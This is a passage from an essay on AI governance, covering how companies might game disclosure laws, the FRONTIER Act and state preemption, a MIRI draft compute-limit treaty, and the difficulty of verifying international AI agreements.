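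Companies can also comply with a disclosure law without serving its purpose. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi says Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept another as its real policy. He doubts anyone could specify a risk report that a company could not game.

The FRONTIER Act would go further, with licensed outside assessors and both civil and criminal penalties. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors hoped for a floor vote in December, and that the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. That seems safer while nobody knows which rules work, though companies would have to follow several sets of rules. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats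 will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain with Trump still in the White House.

International law is further behind. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights and democracy and does not limit what anyone may build. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would set a strict limit. A training run of 10^24 operations needs only about 290 H100 chips for 100 days, so the treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 such chips, worth about half a million dollars. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would undermine the limit. Inspectors would therefore be monitoring universities and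 fairly small companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would fully apply.

Amodei would start with narrower agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons and a duty to test powerful models before release. Neither would require the United States or China to give up its position, which matters because, as Trager observes, arms control generally fails when it limits the powerful. Trager favours an arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, in which a few countries keep the technology. For AI, that might slow the spread of dangerous models, but it would leave the two main rivals free to race. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes giving a body linked to the United Nations authority over the most dangerous systems and having the countries most exposed to the risks help set the standards. That would be fairer, but the US and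 Chinese governments would both have to accept it.

Either government could break such a treaty by moving its best work into a secret military project. The other government would probably see the building, but to learn what was happening inside, it would need monitoring equipment that nobody has yet shown to work, inspectors whom neither side has agreed to admit, or an informant on the project.
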